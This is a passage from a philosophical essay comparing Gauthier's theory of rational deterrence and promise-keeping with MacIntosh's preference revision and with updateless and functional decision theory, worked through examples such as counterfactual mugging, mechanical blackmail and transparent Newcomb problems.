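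Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the threat-ignorer to refuse and die. On the revised principle, he can give up the coconut, because his disposition has turned out to be bad for him. But if he would have died some time ago without the disposition, he is better off for having acquired it even if he dies today, so the principle again implies that he should refuse. Parfit adds to the example that a rescue party has just landed, so the man would soon be free if he handed over the coconut.

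It is hard to believe that refusing would be rational here. Gauthier could require that a disposition still benefit the agent when she acts on it. But the farmer no longer benefits from being trustworthy once his crops are in, so Gauthier would lose his result about promises, which is the one he most wanted to keep.

### Revising one's preferences

MacIntosh thinks that both of Gauthier's theories reduce to the standard one. The farmer's intention to return the help is useful until his neighbour has helped him. After that, he would do better intending not to return it. If he always ought to have whichever intention is best, he will switch, and his neighbour will foresee this and refuse to help. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. It arises because the agent keeps judging her intentions by the same desires, while the intentions that best serve those desires change.

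This objection generalizes Vorobej's, and it seems stronger against the 1984 theory than against the later one. Under the 1994 test, the farmer must choose only among acts compatible with his promise, so he can switch only if he is free to set that restriction aside. Gauthier answered, in correspondence with MacIntosh, that an agent whose commitments would revert does not have the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees, but he doubts that an agent whose desires stay the same can deliberate in a way that avoids reversion.

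He therefore proposes that A change its preferences. At first A wants as little harm as possible. The best way to achieve this is to come to want as little harm as possible *unless B attacks*, and in that case to want retaliation above all. A can then sincerely intend to retaliate, because retaliating would maximize its expected utility on its new preferences. It also has no reason to change back after an attack, since that would prevent the retaliation it now wants. MacIntosh uses the same idea to answer Lewis's footnote, arguing that A should reorder all its desires so that retaliation comes first if B attacks, rather than simply add a desire for retaliation that clashes with the others.

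MacIntosh thinks it can be rational to give up a preference in order to satisfy it. He imagines that someone will give you a thing you badly want only if you come to want very much not to have it. In his view, you should change your preference, because the aim of rational choice is to bring about what you now prefer, even if you will not be able to enjoy it. People who make wills do something similar, since they will not be there to see their families inherit.

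This would make retaliation rational, but it does not justify the 1984 inference, because Gauthier held A's preferences fixed. It also depends on whether a rational agent can change her preferences. A hypnotist or a pill might change them, but MacIntosh claims in his 2013 article that a fully rational agent would need no such help. Her desires would change automatically when changing them served her existing ones, much as her beliefs change in response to evidence. That is doubtful for the same reason that the toxin puzzle is difficult. Evidence for a belief bears on whether the belief is true, whereas the million dollars is a reason to *acquire* a desire to drink the toxin and does not make a day of illness more attractive.

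## How updateless and functional decision theory compare with Gauthier's argument

MacIntosh makes retaliation rational by changing A's preferences. Updateless and functional decision theory, which come from outside academic philosophy, keep those preferences fixed and change what A compares when it decides.

### Updateless decision theory

The earlier of the two theories, updateless decision theory (UDT), got its name on the web forum Less Wrong, where Dai (2009) set it out in a post titled *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, receives an input containing all its memories and observations, and must return an output. It treats each possible world as a program that may run the algorithm. For each possible output, it estimates what would happen in these programs if it gave that output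 in response to this input. It then picks the output with the highest expected utility.

When an ordinary agent observes something, she discards the possibilities in which she would not have observed it and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Dai's algorithm skips this step, so a possibility that contradicts the observation still counts as long as something in it depends on how the algorithm would have responded to the observation.

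Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. You have $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks you for the $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. Paying now leaves you with nothing and refusing leaves you with $100, so an act-by-act maximizer refuses. Before the toss, however, someone who would pay can expect half of $10,100, or $5,050, while someone who would refuse can expect only $100. A UDT agent therefore pays. Being willing to pay costs $50 on average, so it is worthwhile even with a fairly poor predictor, provided it raises the chance of getting the $10,000 on tails by more than one percentage point.

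In many problems, an agent who doesn't update makes the same choices as one who does. Dai imagines an urn with five red and five white balls, and an agent who must say before each draw how likely the next ball is to be red. Even if she doesn't update, her best answer is the proportion of red balls among those remaining, because her answer after one sequence of draws does not affect her score after another.

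The 2009 version of UDT chose the best output only for the input it had received, rather than choosing a whole policy. A commenter on the post suggested consulting a lookup table with the best output for every possible input, and a follow-up post in February 2010 proposed optimizing the "global strategy". In this later version, an agent should follow the policy that looks best before she takes any observation into account.

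### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a good prediction matches the agent's decision because the predictor's model of her reasoning produces the same decision. This relation is called *subjunctive dependence*, meaning that the prediction varies with the output of the agent's decision procedure, but her act does not cause the prediction.

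Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that output matters. It differs from CDT in what the agent imagines changing:

- CDT picks the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*).
- FDT picks the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)).

E(V) is expected utility, and "do" means setting a variable and recalculating everything that depends on it. P stands for the agent's beliefs, G for her picture of what depends on what, and *x* for what she has observed. She takes *x* as a known fact in the CDT formula, but in the FDT formula *x* only identifies which output she is choosing, the one her procedure gives when she observes *x*. FDT therefore lets her consider possibilities in which she observes something else.

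This formula selects an act, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in two notes that they prefer a version that selects a policy. They think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is incomplete, since it does not explain how to work out what depends subjunctively on what. The agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By ordinary mathematical reasoning, the agent could conclude that if FDT gave a different output, a box in front of her would contain a round square. In the simple cases below, it is clear enough what the predictor would do, but a general theory needs a rule for working out what would follow from such a supposition.

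### Retaliation as part of a policy

A can ignore policies of unprovoked attack on B and choose between retaliating and holding back if attacked. The earlier utilities were 1 for peace, 0.4 for an unanswered attack and 0 for an attack with retaliation. If B attacks with probability 0.1 when A's policy is to retaliate and 0.5 when it is to hold back, retaliating has an expected utility of 0.9 and holding back 0.7. The figures and the threshold are Gauthier's, except that the probabilities now depend on A's policy rather than on an intention.

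Now suppose that B attacks. A CDT agent compares 0 for retaliating with 0.4 for holding back, so she holds back. An FDT agent reasons that if her procedure responded to an attack by holding back, B would have been much more likely to attack in the first place. She therefore still compares 0.9 for a procedure that retaliates with 0.7 for one that holds back, so she retaliates and gets 0.

This reasoning requires B's decision to correlate strongly enough with what A would do. Suppose B attacks half the time when it expects A to hold back and a tenth of the time when it expects retaliation. If B's expectations are right 60% of the time, the chance of attack is 0.26 against a retaliator and 0.34 against an agent who holds back. Retaliating is then worth 0.74 and holding back about 0.80, so UDT and FDT recommend holding back. With these figures, UDT and FDT recommend retaliation only if B is right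 more than about 69% of the time.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss blackmail rather than nuclear retaliation. In their example, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim has just received her blackmail letter.

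A CDT agent would rather lose $1,000 than $1 million, so she pays, and the blackmailer can foresee this. An FDT agent compares two ways her procedure could respond to the letter. If it pays, the blackmailer will send the letter and the agent will lose $1,000. If it refuses, the blackmailer will send the letter only by mistake, and the agent will then lose $1 million. Refusing is better as long as such mistakes happen less than 0.1% of the time. At a rate of 0.09%, the expected loss is $900, so she refuses even with the letter in her hand. At 0.11% it is $1,100, so she pays. (The paper prints this last rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since the expected loss would then be only $110.)

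The FDT agent is resisting a threat, while Gauthier's agent is making one. Both are willing to accept a loss in a certain situation, and that willingness makes the situation less likely to arise. But the two policies can conflict. If B adopts a policy of attacking regardless of what A would do, the chance of attack no longer depends on A's policy, and A has no reason to retaliate. Choosing policies instead of acts does not by itself settle which side should adapt to the other.

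### Where the verdicts differ

The table below assumes that the predictors are reliable and that the agent made a sincere commitment in advance, except where it says otherwise.

| Should the agent... | CDT | Gauthier 1984 | Gauthier 1994 | UDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return help that she got by promising to return it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| retaliate, if the attacker had tried to predict whether she would? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
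| retaliate, if the attacker had responded only to her intention? | No | Yes | No | No |
| refuse blackmail, having decided nothing in advance? | No | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows the largest difference in practice. Gauthier's argument starts from an intention the agent has actually formed. If A's leader had never thought about an attack before the missiles were in the air, she would have no rational intention to carry out, and Gauthier's argument would give her no reason to retaliate. UDT and FDT would give her a reason if B had based its decision on a good prediction of what she would do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents can adopt the best predisposition "on the fly". This makes their theory more demanding, because it can require someone to accept the harm of keeping a commitment she never made.

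In the third row, the intention is separate from the act. A hypnotist can give A the intention to retaliate, and B detects the intention and responds to nothing else, so the chance of attack is 0.1 whatever A would do afterwards. Having the intention and retaliating is worth 0.9, but having it and holding back is worth 0.94, so UDT recommends holding back. The intention-to-action principle still recommends retaliation, because it was rational to acquire the intention and A foresaw that B might attack anyway.

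Gauthier could reply that an agent who will not retaliate does not really have the deterrent intention. But if having the intention requires that A would act on it, then B is detecting what A would do, and UDT also recommends retaliation. The theories disagree only if A can have the intention and still not retaliate.

The toxin puzzle is ambiguous in the same way. A UDT agent drinks if the scholar can tell what she intends only by working out what she will do in the morning. She does not drink if he detects a state of mind at midnight that leaves the morning's decision open. Gauthier would drink in both cases, because his reasons for drinking come from his reasons for forming the intention.

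FDT also takes account of things that the agent's intentions could not affect. Schwarz imagines a man who is certain that having children would make his life miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children. Gauthier's theory avoids this result because it counts only what the agent's own way of deliberating makes possible, and the man's deliberation makes no difference to whether he was born. This seems to be a point in Gauthier's favour.

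### The argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a principle much like Gauthier's when they discuss a problem with two transparent boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take only box B on seeing both boxes full, and nothing otherwise. Suppose you see that both are full. Under CDT you should take both, since you would get an extra $1,000, but under FDT you should take only box B, because people who would take both seldom find $1 million there.

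Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a CDT agent would precommit to taking only box B if she knew about the problem in advance. If it is rational to precommit to an act, they argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Gauthier's principle requires an actual intention, whereas theirs depends only on which precommitment the agent would have made. They add that real precommitments take foresight and can be burdensome, and Gauthier makes the same point with his example of the night tied to a couch.

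A critic of either principle can agree that it would be rational to bind yourself to an act but deny that the act is rational when nothing binds you. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some causal decision theorists hold this view. They reply that a correct theory should recommend its own use, while CDT recommends that agents stop using it for future problems of this kind. Gauthier similarly complains that on the standard view a rational agent has to outwit her own rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares ultimately rest their case on the tendency of FDT agents to end up with more, which they say gives the argument from precommitment its force.

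### Schwarz's objection and the reply about fairness

Schwarz thinks this gives absurd advice to someone who is already facing blackmail. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying $1, and you will never be in this situation again. He thinks you should obviously pay. If you were the sort of person who refuses, you would probably not have received the threat, but he considers that irrelevant now: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

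FDT tells you to refuse in this case only if the blackmailer is reliable enough. If ruin would cost you $1 million, refusing to pay $1 is better only if she wrongly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, which leaves open whether her error rate is that low. If it is, FDT does tell you to accept ruin rather than pay $1, and the objection stands.

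Lewis made much the same objection to Gauthier when he said that forming the intention could be right and retaliating wrong. Schwarz allows that an engineer might do well to build an agent who refuses blackmail, but he denies that this makes refusing rational. Lewis was judging two acts by the same agent, while Schwarz separates the agent's act from her design, since the victim in his example need not have done anything before the letter arrived. Schwarz would prefer to design a CDT agent who cares about others and has enough pride to want to take a blackmailer down with her, which resembles MacIntosh's proposal.

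Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about the $1 case from neutral premises. He also disputes that FDT agents do better, because among people who have received a blackmail letter, those who pay do better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely they receive one. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) compares choosing between these measures to choosing the independent variable in an experiment. We can vary the act and keep the prediction fixed, or vary the decision theory and let the prediction change with it.

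A defender of CDT can say that the second experiment simply rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problems are *fair*, meaning that the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. A problem that punished people for following CDT as such would be unfair. But the predictor fills box B based only on which boxes it expects you to take, so anyone who predictably takes only box B can get the million, however they reach that decision. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than CDT, though they admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely.

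This is a good answer to the charge that the problems are rigged against CDT, but it does not settle which experiment matters. As Schwarz points out, a causal decision theorist will say that the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. The problem is fair only if the prediction counts as depending on the agent's behaviour in the relevant sense, which a causal decision theorist denies.

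### Who cited Gauthier

Dai does not mention Gauthier in his post, which he describes as a synthesis of ideas from the forum with some of his own. Yudkowsky and Soares include Gauthier in a list of writers who explored "ideas reminiscent of FDT", but they cite only his 1994 article and do not discuss it. Schwarz refereed a version of their paper for a philosophy journal. One of his complaints was that their proposal closely resembled the one in *Morals by Agreement*, which they did not mention.

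Greene groups *Morals by Agreement* with two other theories that try to connect rationality more closely with success. One is Edward McClennen's *resolute choice* (1990), on which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out even where she would choose differently if starting afresh. The other is Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* (2010), on which an agent acts as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, given her initial beliefs. Forum writers have named these two as the nearest forerunners of UDT. Resolute choice, like Gauthier's view, requires the agent to have actually adopted a plan. Cohesive decision theory is closer to UDT because it does not require this.

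No text on UDT or FDT appears to cite "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" as a forerunner, although one could easily exist among the many forum posts on the subject. The 1984 article is a precursor in that it came first and its reasoning is similar, but there is no evidence that it influenced either theory.

### Why the 1984 view is closer to UDT

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite one article by Gauthier, but in it he gives up the view closest to theirs. He describes that earlier view as subordinating later deliberation to earlier deliberation. He rejects it because a rational agent "will update her assessment" once her threat has failed, a step that UDT leaves out.

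The 1994 test agrees with UDT when a commitment has left you better off. In another problem that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will rescue you from the desert only if she believes you will pay her $1,000 in town. Once in town, you are much better off than if you had made no promise, so you should pay under both the 1994 test and FDT.

The 1984 view and the 1994 test disagree when the commitment has turned out badly. In Gauthier's harvest example with a 20% chance of bad luck, an unlucky farmer should keep his unconditional promise under both the 1984 view and UDT, but should break it under the 1994 test. Similarly, suppose you sincerely resolved before the coin toss to pay in counterfactual mugging. If the coin lands heads, keeping the resolution leaves you with nothing, whereas you would have had $100 if you had never made it. You should pay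 under the 1984 view but refuse under the 1994 test.

Gauthier's reason for changing his mind applies equally to UDT and FDT, since an agent who carries out a disastrous threat knows that she is making her life go badly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent will take the option with the better expected result even if it gives her low utility in her actual situation. Gauthier's 1994 theory allows something similar only within a general policy. Someone who faces the coin toss many times may pay on heads if her past and expected winnings from the policy more than cover the payment, but someone who faces it only once should keep her $100.
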